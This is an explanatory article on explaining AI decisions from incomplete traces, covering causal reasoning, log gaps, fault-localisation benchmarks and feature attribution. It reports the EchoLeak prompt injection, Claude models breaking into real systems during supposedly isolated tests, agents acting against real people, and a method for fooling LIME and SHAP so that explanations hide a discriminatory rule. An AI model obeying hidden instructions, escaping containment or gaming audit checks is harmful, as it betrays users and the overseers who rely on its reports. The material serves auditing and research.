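# Explaining AI decisions from incomplete traces without mistaking correlation for cause

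## What an explanation of a decision claims

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system gave its output, such as why a bank's model refused a loan or a screening tool rejected a résumé. Applicants want explanations so they can contest a decision or learn what to change before they reapply. Auditors use them to look for discrimination, and engineers use them to look for faults. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date explainable AI as an organised research field to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme to fund it and the European Union adopted the GDPR, a data protection law that they read as containing a right to explanation.

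People explain a decision using its trace, the record it left: inputs, outputs, logs, any reasoning the model wrote, and sometimes numbers from inside the model. The trace is usually incomplete, and much of what it contains accompanied the decision without causing it.

### One refused loan and three explanations

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave two versions of an invented loan application to Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. Both versions described an applicant who earned $197,930 a year, had a credit score of 743 and a debt-to-income ratio of 12.4%, and wanted $73,937 for a vacation. The model rejected the version written in casual language and approved the one written in formal language.

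The model wrote out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before each answer. For the casual version, it objected to the loan's purpose, writing that a vacation was a "significant red flag" and suggested poor priorities. For the formal version, it again noted that the spending was discretionary, but wrote that the applicant's finances outweighed the concern.

An analyst could also run a feature attribution method, which scores each input by its estimated contribution to the output. If the loan's purpose scored highest and the amount second highest, that ranking would seem to confirm what the model wrote.

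Another kind of explanation describes what happens inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a smaller Gemma model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. Approval rates were almost the same, at 27.13% and 27.27%, but the average internal difference between paired applications grew through nearly the whole model. When the researchers multiplied that difference by forty and added it to certain middle layers, the model refused almost all of 32 applications with White-associated names that it had previously approved. Differences taken from pairs of names within one racial group had a much weaker effect.

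All of these could pass for an answer to "why did the model refuse?", but they are claims about different things. The ranking divides credit among inputs according to a scoring rule. The chain of thought is text the model produced, which may or may not match what caused the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann's finding concerns what a signal can do at many times its natural strength. With the signal at its natural strength, only 22 of the 1,500 pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the other.

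### What a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It turns the input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using weights that training has fixed, and hands a new list to the next. In a lightly simplified version of the notation in Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, with x for the input, y for the output and n layers:

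a₀ = x,  aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, n,  y = aₙ

The intermediate lists are the activations. In a language model, the output is a score for every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks a word or fragment, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the chain again. Tripathy and Buckmann allowed only two continuations, one for approval and one for denial, so the decision was whichever scored higher.

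None of these numbers is labelled as a reason, so someone has to supply the reasons afterwards, using a method or text separate from the computation. This is called a post-hoc explanation. A chain of thought is harder to classify because the model writes it before the answer and then processes it as input while producing the answer. The text may therefore be both an account of the decision and part of its cause.

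### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince a reader even when it is wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process by which the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model works. So evidence that users find an explanation helpful, or that experts find it reasonable, doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that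 if people could judge by eye whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

They also argue for judging how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong.

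*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same distinction to recent tools that describe activations in words, and adds the condition that the check on an explanation must be able to refute it. A method fails this condition if randomising the model's weights leaves the method's output unchanged, because that output doesn't depend on what the model learned.

### Three levels of causal question

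The usual way to sort claims about causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sets out three levels, each with its own kind of formula.

Association has the form P(y | x), the probability of y given that x has been observed. An example is how often casually worded applications in a bank's log end in refusal.

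An interventional probability, written P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y when someone sets x to a chosen value and then observes z. An example is the probability that the model refuses an application after someone rewrites it in casual language.

Counterfactuals have the form P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened. For example, if an applicant wrote casually and the model refused, this is the probability that the model would have approved a formal version.

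Evidence from one level does not settle questions on a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost every structural causal model, observations alone do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. A structural causal model is a set of equations that specify how each variable gets its value from others.

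A mortgage experiment illustrates the step from intervention to counterfactual. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built 8,373 pairs from real applications and submitted both versions to four language models. One version used the figures for the property's actual neighbourhood, where a minority group was concentrated. The other used the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. For majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with the actual figures and 34.0% with the substituted ones.

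The two rates alone show only that, with the other figures, the model would have approved between 38% and 100% of the applications it refused with the Hispanic neighbourhood's figures. The share is 38% if every application refused with the other figures was also refused with the Hispanic neighbourhood's figures (the gap of 20.7 points divided by 54.7), and 100% if no application was refused with both. Agarwal and colleagues ran both versions of every application with the randomness switched off, so they know whether each applicant's decision changed and can calculate the exact share.

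Pearl illustrates the difficulty with a drug trial, in which nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Unlike a patient, a network can be run again from the same starting point if someone kept the input, the weights and the settings of the random number generator. If any of these is missing, the investigator has to use the general three-step method that Joshi and colleagues describe. The first step, abduction, is to infer from the record the unrecorded factors that shaped this particular run. The second, action, is to change the one thing in question. The third, prediction, is to work out the effect of that change while holding the inferred factors fixed.

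### The refusal example

Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to the internals of a language model. Their example is a different kind of refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused (y = 1) or complied with (y = 0) and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict y from the activations h at some layer. If the probe succeeds, p(y | h) differs from p(y). At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate p(y). At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak (wording meant to get round the model's safeguards) succeeded, and asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt.

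| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a probe predicts refusal from a layer | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention: overwriting the layer changes the refusal rate | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
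| Counterfactual: for one prompt, a given change would have led to refusal | In this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first limit exists because a layer can contain information that no later layer uses. The second exists because a network may have several mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, and an experiment on one of them gives little evidence about the rest.

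Researchers often state their findings more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues used a language model to grade 185 claims from 50 papers on model internals, and 53.5% of the claims were worded at a higher level than the method could support. For 12.4%, the gap was two levels. The 53.5% figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as full causal claims, which many authors probably do not intend. A more lenient count lowered it to 47%, and seven language models that repeated the grading agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. Even so, someone who relies on a paper's abstract for an explanation has a roughly even chance of concluding more than the experiment showed.

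### Fixing the question

"Why did the model refuse?" is several questions, and an investigator has to choose among them before looking for evidence.

An explanation can be about one decision or about decisions in general. Over 1,490 pairs of applications, Gemma 3 27B approved the formal version 4.4 percentage points more often than the casual one, and its reasoning cited tone in only 2.4% of the pairs where the decision flipped. This is good evidence of a general tendency but much weaker evidence about the vacation loan. Arcuschin and colleagues took one answer per version with randomness on, so the two decisions might have differed by chance. Across their experiments, between 5% and 20% of pairs came out differently. If the rate here were 10%, a net effect of 4.4 points would mean that about seven pairs in a hundred favoured the formal version and three favoured the casual one, so any single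 flip could well be due to chance. The formal version also mentioned the applicant's family, which the excerpt of the casual one did not, so even a flip that repeated every time might be partly due to that difference.

Anyone explaining a decision must also choose an alternative to compare it with. Both versions of the application asked for a vacation loan, so the loan's purpose cannot by itself explain why the model treated them differently. It might well explain a difference between this decision and the decision on a loan of the same size to repair a roof. The model's stated reason could therefore be a faithful answer to "why refuse this and not a repair loan?" but useless as an answer to "why refuse this and not the formal version?" Checking whether the purpose matters in the first comparison would require running the repair application as well.

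An explanation must also specify which output it explains. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B refused the two versions of an application at nearly equal rates, so an audit of the decisions alone would have found almost no difference. But where it refused both versions, it listed significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons by state and group.

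Explanations also differ in whether they cite inputs or internal states. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know which inputs would change the outcome, not which layer was involved. An engineer checking whether a bias could resurface has reason to examine the internal states, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, even when the outputs look fair.

The choice that causes the most confusion is whether to explain the model or the world. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation" in explainable AI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. The claim that a model marks down people who borrow for vacations is about the model, so it could be true even if those people never default. Whether they default more often than other borrowers is a separate question about the world.

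A small invented case shows how far the two can diverge. Let a model's risk score be f = x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's debt ratio, and let x₂ be the average debt ratio in the neighbourhood, which the model ignores. Put both on a standard scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let them follow a joint normal distribution, and let their correlation be 0.8. Someone who learns that x₂ = 1 should expect a score of

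E[f | x₂ = 1] = 0.8,

because people in indebted neighbourhoods tend to have debts. Someone who reaches into the form and sets x₂ to 1 should expect

E[f | do(x₂ = 1)] = 0,

the same as before, since the model never uses x₂. An attribution method built on the first quantity gives the neighbourhood credit for the score, and a method built on the second gives it none.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on how the explanation will be used. A loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model, because changing an input the model ignores will not get them a loan. A scientist studying a disease may prefer one that is true to the data, because a gene related to the disease is of interest even if the model relied on a correlated gene instead.

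Mistaking correlation for cause has consequences in audits. Afroogh and colleagues cite work in which explanations made a model appear to depend on race when it depended on age, because the two were correlated in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even less often. The resulting feature rankings have other uses, but they don't show what caused a refusal. Even a true intervention on the model shows only what affects the model's decision. If an analyst raises the income on the form and the model approves, the result doesn't show whether a higher income would have made this person repay.

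### Estimands and confounders

Once the question is fixed, the investigator can write down the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer it. For the general question about wording, this is the difference between P(refuse | do(casual)) and P(refuse | do(formal)). The estimand is identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions together allow only one value.

The commonest obstacle is a confounder, something that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Suppose a bank has a log of past applications, half of them casual and half formal, and cannot run its model again. Suppose also that people who want money for a vacation tend to write casually: 75% of the casual applications are for vacations, against 25% of the formal ones. The model, in this invented case, ignores wording altogether. It refuses 60% of vacation loans and 20% of the others. The log will then show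 refusal rates of

casual: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50%
formal: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 30%

Wording appears to cost applicants 20 points, and its true effect is zero.

If the log records the purpose of each loan, Pearl's adjustment formula recovers the truth. Writing X for the wording, Y for the decision and z for the purpose,

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The formula averages the refusal rates for each purpose, weighting each purpose by its share of the whole log, which here is one half. For both wordings, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%, so the apparent effect disappears.

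If the log does not record the purpose of the loan, the sum cannot be calculated. A second model that refuses 50% of casual applications and 30% of formal ones, whatever the money is for, would leave the same log, and its decisions do depend on wording. The estimand is therefore not identifiable. A longer log from the same bank would not help, because the two models would still produce identical entries. Explanations that fit the same evidence equally well are rivals, and part of judging an explanation is looking for its rivals.

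The adjustment also depends on the assumption that purpose is the only thing influencing both wording and refusal. Pearl notes that in a case like this the assumption cannot be tested against the data, so the analyst has to defend it on other grounds.

The same mistake is possible inside a network. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that accurately predicts refusal from a layer's activations. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. For example, it might detect words about weapons. The probe would be just as accurate, but changing the activations it reads might not affect the refusal. Intervening on those activations would show whether they do. Similarly, the bank could answer its question by running the model on reworded applications, if it still had the model.

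After settling the question about the refused vacation loan, the investigator checks what the trace records and what it lacks. The next step is to work out what the ranking of inputs, the model's own account of its reasoning, and its activations can each support. The investigator tests any cause they suggest by changing it and watching the output, then looks for other explanations that would fit the results equally well. Claims that the model believed or intended something come after that, because they go further beyond the record than a claim about wording does. Finally, the investigator calculates how uncertain the explanation is and reports it in words no stronger than the evidence.

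## Checking what the trace records and what it lacks

The refused vacation loan left a short trace: an application, the model's reasoning and a decision. Many AI systems now work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps. They call tools such as a browser or a payment service and choose each step based on earlier results, so their traces can run to hundreds of entries. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a log may hold the model's inputs, its outputs (including its reasoning and tool requests), what the tools returned, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Any of these can be missing, and each gap rules out different conclusions.

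### How records come to be incomplete

Some facts never enter the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that decides to open a support ticket. The software running the agent records that the request was sent, and the ticket service creates the ticket, but the software crashes before saving the reply. From this log alone, an investigator can tell that the agent made the request but not whether a ticket exists. Logs can also omit inputs. If a log keeps what each part of an agent wrote but not what it read, an investigator can't tell whether a part ignored a warning or never received it.

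Redaction removes the content of events from a trace but keeps their order. There are good reasons to redact, since prompts often contain personal data, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) accepts redacted logs in routine incident reports. An investigator can still see that the agent consulted its memory just before it acted, but not what it found there. This makes it easy to assume that the memory caused the action because it was consulted first.

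A summary contains what seemed important to the person or program that wrote it. If an investigator later suspects a factor the summary doesn't mention, the omission is only weak evidence that the factor was absent from the run. Jarmak warns in particular against rewriting a record in place, because the lost material can't then be restored. The same problem affects an agent's own memory, since once the agent overwrites an entry, an investigator can no longer tell what the model read when it made an earlier decision. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore recommends a tamper-resistant record of changes to memory.

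Companies also delete logs on a schedule. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions a no-logging option at Google under which logs lasted 72 hours. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers an option to have nothing stored by default. After deletion, an investigator can still test how the system behaves today but cannot tie that behaviour to the decision in dispute. Uneven deletion also biases the logs that remain. If ordinary conversations are deleted after 30 days and flagged ones are kept for two years, a sample of year-old logs will consist largely of flagged conversations, and a misconduct rate calculated from it will be far too high.

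Other evidence exists, but the investigator cannot get it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the prompts and the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues point out that two explanations therefore remain possible. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. When the weights are also secret, outsiders cannot read or change the activations, so they cannot test claims about the internal mechanism. They can only vary the inputs, and only while the company still offers the same version of the model.

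Companies can agree to give outsiders access to such evidence. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR, an outside evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. When a search of the logs finds no sign of something, the reliability of that finding depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic's own first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident.

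The amount of material in a record is a poor guide to which questions it can answer. The UK's AI Security Institute reviewed all 122 runs of a test in which some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, but still could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real (*Incident Report*, 2026).

### Would the record look different?

A better check is to list the candidate causes and ask, for each pair, whether the trace would look different if one had been at work and not the other. If it would not, the investigator cannot distinguish between them by analyzing that trace.

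For the vacation loan, the record would look the same whether the cause was the casual wording, the family details in the formal version, or chance. If chance were the whole explanation, repeated runs would give both versions about the same refusal rate. Running a formal application without the family details would help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of those details.

For systems with some randomness, the comparison is between probabilities. By Bayes' rule, for causes A and B,

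P(A | record) / P(B | record) = [P(record | A) / P(record | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the record is equally probable under both causes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record does not change the odds between them. An investigator may still favour cause A because faults of that kind are more common, but the report should state that this preference comes from general knowledge of the system.

Redaction can create this situation. In two invented runs, an agent is supposed to update ticket A. A planner chooses a label for the ticket, and a memory component passes a label on. A resolver then looks up that label in a register, where "current" means ticket A and "previous" means ticket B.

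| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Either run, labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses a label | previous | current | removed |
| Memory passes on a label | previous | previous | removed |
| Resolver finds the ticket | B | B | B |
| Tool updates the ticket | B changed | B changed | B changed |
| Verifier checks the result | failed: A expected | failed: A expected | failed: A expected |

In run 1 the planner made the mistake and memory passed it on, while in run 2 the planner was right and memory swapped the label. The engineer needs to repair a different component in each case, but with the labels removed the two logs are identical. A program that reads the redacted log must treat both runs alike, so if it always names a single origin, it will be wrong about at least one of them. If the two faults are equally common, no method that always names an origin will be right more than half the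 time on average. A difference elsewhere in the log, such as a slower memory step in run 2, would help only someone who knew that swaps take longer.

### An experiment with planted faults

Zhu and Pu (2026) built the benchmark *TelemetrySuffBench* around pairs like this. They generated 312 traces of agents updating tickets, documents and orders, with 96 clean runs and 216 faulty runs that form 108 pairs. In each faulty run, they planted a valid but wrong reference at one of nine components. Nothing visibly went wrong until a later step looked up the reference and the agent changed the wrong record. The two runs in a pair had the same task, symptom and final failure, but the fault began in different places.

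They then showed five language models six versions, or views, of every trace. The full view contained everything except the answer. The content-redacted view replaced inputs, outputs and retrieved material with a placeholder. The metadata view kept event types, statuses, tool names and tool arguments. The structural view kept little more than the order of events, their statuses and the links between them. The last two views kept only fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral standard for recording what software does, and OpenInference, which extends it to AI applications.

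Each model had to determine whether a fault had occurred and at which event it began. The detection score is F1, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| View | Detecting a fault (F1) | Naming the exact origin |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, OpenTelemetry, OpenInference | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Content-redacted | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
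| Structural | 82.7–100% | 0% |

Monitoring that catches nearly every failure can thus be almost useless for explaining one. Few answers in the metadata view were right, and 97.9% of all answers there pointed to the step where the agent changed the wrong record. That step was the most conspicuous event left in the log, but it was a consequence of the fault.

Zhu and Pu divided the contents of a trace into seven groups and removed each in turn from 216 of the traces to find out which information mattered. When they removed the decision content, meaning the reference each component had selected, all five models scored zero on identifying the exact origin. The removal made the paired logs identical, which alone would limit any method to 50%. The models scored far below that limit because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked the reference up, so the zero reflects this tendency as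 well as the missing evidence.

Removing the register and the retrieved source documents lowered accuracy to between 9.0% and 66.0%, depending on the model. With a log of only the decisions, the register, the identity of each component and the verifier's findings, accuracy was 86.1% to 100%. Four of the five models did as well or better when tool inputs and state changes were removed from the full trace, so a longer log is not always more useful.

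### Declining to answer

When two origins would leave the same record, the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu tested whether the models would give it, using 72 of the pairs. They measured two kinds of error:

false-answer rate = ambiguous cases given a single origin / all ambiguous cases
unnecessary-abstention rate = answerable cases called insufficient / all answerable cases

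Naming a single origin on an ambiguous case counts as a false answer even if it matches the planted fault, because nothing in the record supported it. Both rates are necessary because a model can get a perfect score on the second by always naming an origin, or on the first by never naming one.

All the models were told to abstain when the evidence did not single out one origin. None named an origin when the ambiguous records were very sparse, but some failed to abstain when the records were ambiguous but still detailed. The table shows results for detailed records under the basic instruction and under a stricter one, which told the model to eliminate the alternative origins before answering.

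| Model | False answers, basic | False answers, stricter | Unnecessary abstentions, basic | Unnecessary abstentions, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two models named a unique origin in every detailed ambiguous case, whatever the instruction. The stricter wording also lowered the share of all cases these two handled correctly, counting both right origins and right abstentions, from about 38% to about 26%. On a fresh set of traces, the stricter wording reduced DeepSeek's false answers, so the exact rates depend on the sample. Someone who gets a confident diagnosis of a redacted log from a language model should still run the pairwise test before relying on it.

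The benchmark's main weakness is that its faults are synthetic and nearly all of one type. A small second experiment used a different fault, in which a component accepted evidence that it should have reconciled first. GPT-5.6 Sol found the fault's origin in 92% of 25 cases with the full trace and in none without the decision content. The two standards-based views used the same conservative set of fields, so the result applies to a minimal use of these standards. A company that added the selected reference as an extra field would keep the evidence. The detailed ambiguous records also differed from the detailed answerable ones in ways other than ambiguity, which may have affected how readily the models abstained.

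### Failures that nobody planted

Natural failures are more realistic, but nobody knows for certain where they began, so researchers rely on people to label them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, a dataset they call Who&When. They define a decisive error by what would have happened without it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let τ be the actual run, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

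Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours applying this definition to the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best automated method for naming the right agent, using GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at finding the exact step, with 14.2%. In 2026, five methods running on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the same failures.

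Errors are hard to locate partly because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably locate the error from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures of three systems, and recorded every input along with the system's configuration. A GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps identified the faulty step in 17% of failures from the outputs alone and in 30% from the full trace. It identified the responsible component in 54% of failures from the outputs and in 66% from the full trace. Rerunning the system after changing a suspected step raised the accuracy on steps by about three percentage points.

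Even a fuller log doesn't settle what counts as the origin of a failure, and more than one answer can be correct because each answers a different question. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the origin is the invention if correcting it would have saved the run. TraceElephant assigns the failure to the missed check because the system could have recovered until then.

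Long runs make it harder to find where a failure began. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. They define the origin of a failure as the earliest decisive error that was never repaired, and half of the origins came at least 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly price for the cost of two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but missed this one. The researchers' own method did best of the six tested, finding the exact step in 24.1% of the runs and coming within five steps in 37.4%.

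Human annotators also disagree about these cases. When two of them independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of 310 comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Some of the methods' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of the log. The researchers also dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but removes some of the cases in which an investigator should abstain. All three benchmarks of natural failures score methods by accuracy, so a method gains nothing by abstaining.

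Keeping a trace's content helped models locate both planted and natural faults. When Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the TraceElephant failures, the models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of the full traces and in none of the redacted ones. Even with the full content, most attempts to explain these realistic failures were unsuccessful, although the best of the same models had found 97.2% of the planted origins.

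### What to log

The most valuable entry in a trace records a component's decision: which option it selected, what that option referred to at the time, and where the component got it. The trace should also include the complete input to that step, exactly as the model received it, with the instructions, earlier messages and any retrieved documents, because an input reconstructed later may differ from what the model processed.

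Jarmak recommends logging each use of a tool as separate entries for sending the request, receiving the reply and saving the result, all linked by a stable identifier to the step that chose the action. The software should write these entries to permanent storage as it goes, because a crash can erase any still in memory. Summaries should never replace the original entries. To make a rerun possible, Ezell and colleagues would also keep the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is).

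Logs this detailed contain private and commercially sensitive material, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who ask for it. The redaction method also matters. In the ticket example, replacing every label with the same placeholder made the two runs identical. Giving each label its own consistent code would have hidden the labels but kept the difference, because run 1 would show the same code twice and run 2 two different codes.

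An engineer can apply the pairwise test before a real failure occurs. They plant two faults that would need different repairs, run the system with each one, and compare the logs as an investigator would receive them, after redaction and summarising. If the logs match, the engineer knows which field to add while the system can still record it.

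## Explanations that rank the inputs

A feature attribution requires only the input from the trace and a copy of the model that the analyst can still run. The analyst alters the input, or calculates how the output would respond to alterations, and uses the results to score each input feature. The scores give a ranking like the one for the refused vacation loan. Methods differ in which alterations they consider, so the same ranking means different things under different methods.

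### How the methods calculate scores

The gradient of a model's output is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a neural network, software can calculate all the slopes in a single backward pass through the layers.

A slope describes only how the output changes near the given input. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to an income of 1, on some scale, and then stays flat, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). For an applicant with an income of 2, the slope is zero, so an explanation based on slopes assigns no importance to income, even though the applicant scores 1 and would score 0 with no income.

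A method called integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline income of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so income scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1.5, it scores 0.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no access to the model's weights. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The formula's coefficients are the scores. For a text, the copies are usually the same text with some words deleted. For the applicant with an income of 2, the income coefficient is zero if the copies' incomes stay close to 2, and positive if they spread widely enough to reach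 below 1.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the members of a team. In an attribution, the inputs are the team, and the payout is the difference between this output and the model's average output. The calculation starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one moves the expected output. It then averages those movements over every possible order. For n inputs,

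φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of inputs that leaves out i, and v(T) is the expected output when only the inputs in T are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. The best-known method of this type is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

### One model with two sets of Shapley values

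The formula doesn't define how to calculate the expected output when some inputs are unknown. The conditional version averages the output over cases that share the known values, so v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]. The interventional version fixes the known inputs at their values and draws the others from the whole population, even if the combination is unrealistic. This gives v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

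Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the second input always equals the first, and each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For a case with both inputs equal to 1, the expected outputs are:

| Inputs known | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
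| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. The conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25
φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

and the interventional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between this output and the average. The conditional version measures how much learning an input helps someone predict the output. Learning that x₂ is 1 helps as much as learning that x₁ is 1, so the two share the credit. The interventional version measures how much the output changes when someone sets an input and leaves the others alone. Setting x₂ doesn't change the output, so x₁ gets all the credit.

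The second input can receive credit even if it is an imperfect copy of the first. In a similar example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), x₂ matches x₁ only with probability p. Its conditional score at the same point is (p − 0.5)/2, which falls to zero only when x₂ carries no information about x₁. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which is rarely true of facts about people.

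Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model, while Chen and colleagues say the choice depends on the use. The label "SHAP" doesn't show which version an analyst used. Lundberg and Lee defined their method with conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional ones because the conditional ones are hard to compute.

The interventional version also has a weakness, because the analyst has to run the model on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Two other models, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, make the same decision as f = x₁ in every real case. At (1, 1), the interventional scores are 0 and 0.5 for the first of these and 0.25 and 0.25 for the second, while the conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for all three models. The interventional scores therefore reflect a real difference in how the models work, but that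 difference has never affected anyone's decision.

### Manipulation and failed tests

If x₁ were a protected characteristic, a lender could exploit this by replacing f = x₁ with f = x₂, which would move all the interventional credit to x₂ without changing any decision. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed a more general way to fool both LIME and SHAP. They trained a classifier to recognise the artificial inputs these methods generate. Their system applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the artificial inputs, so the explanations described the harmless rule. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from this and later work that post-hoc methods cannot certify a model as fair.

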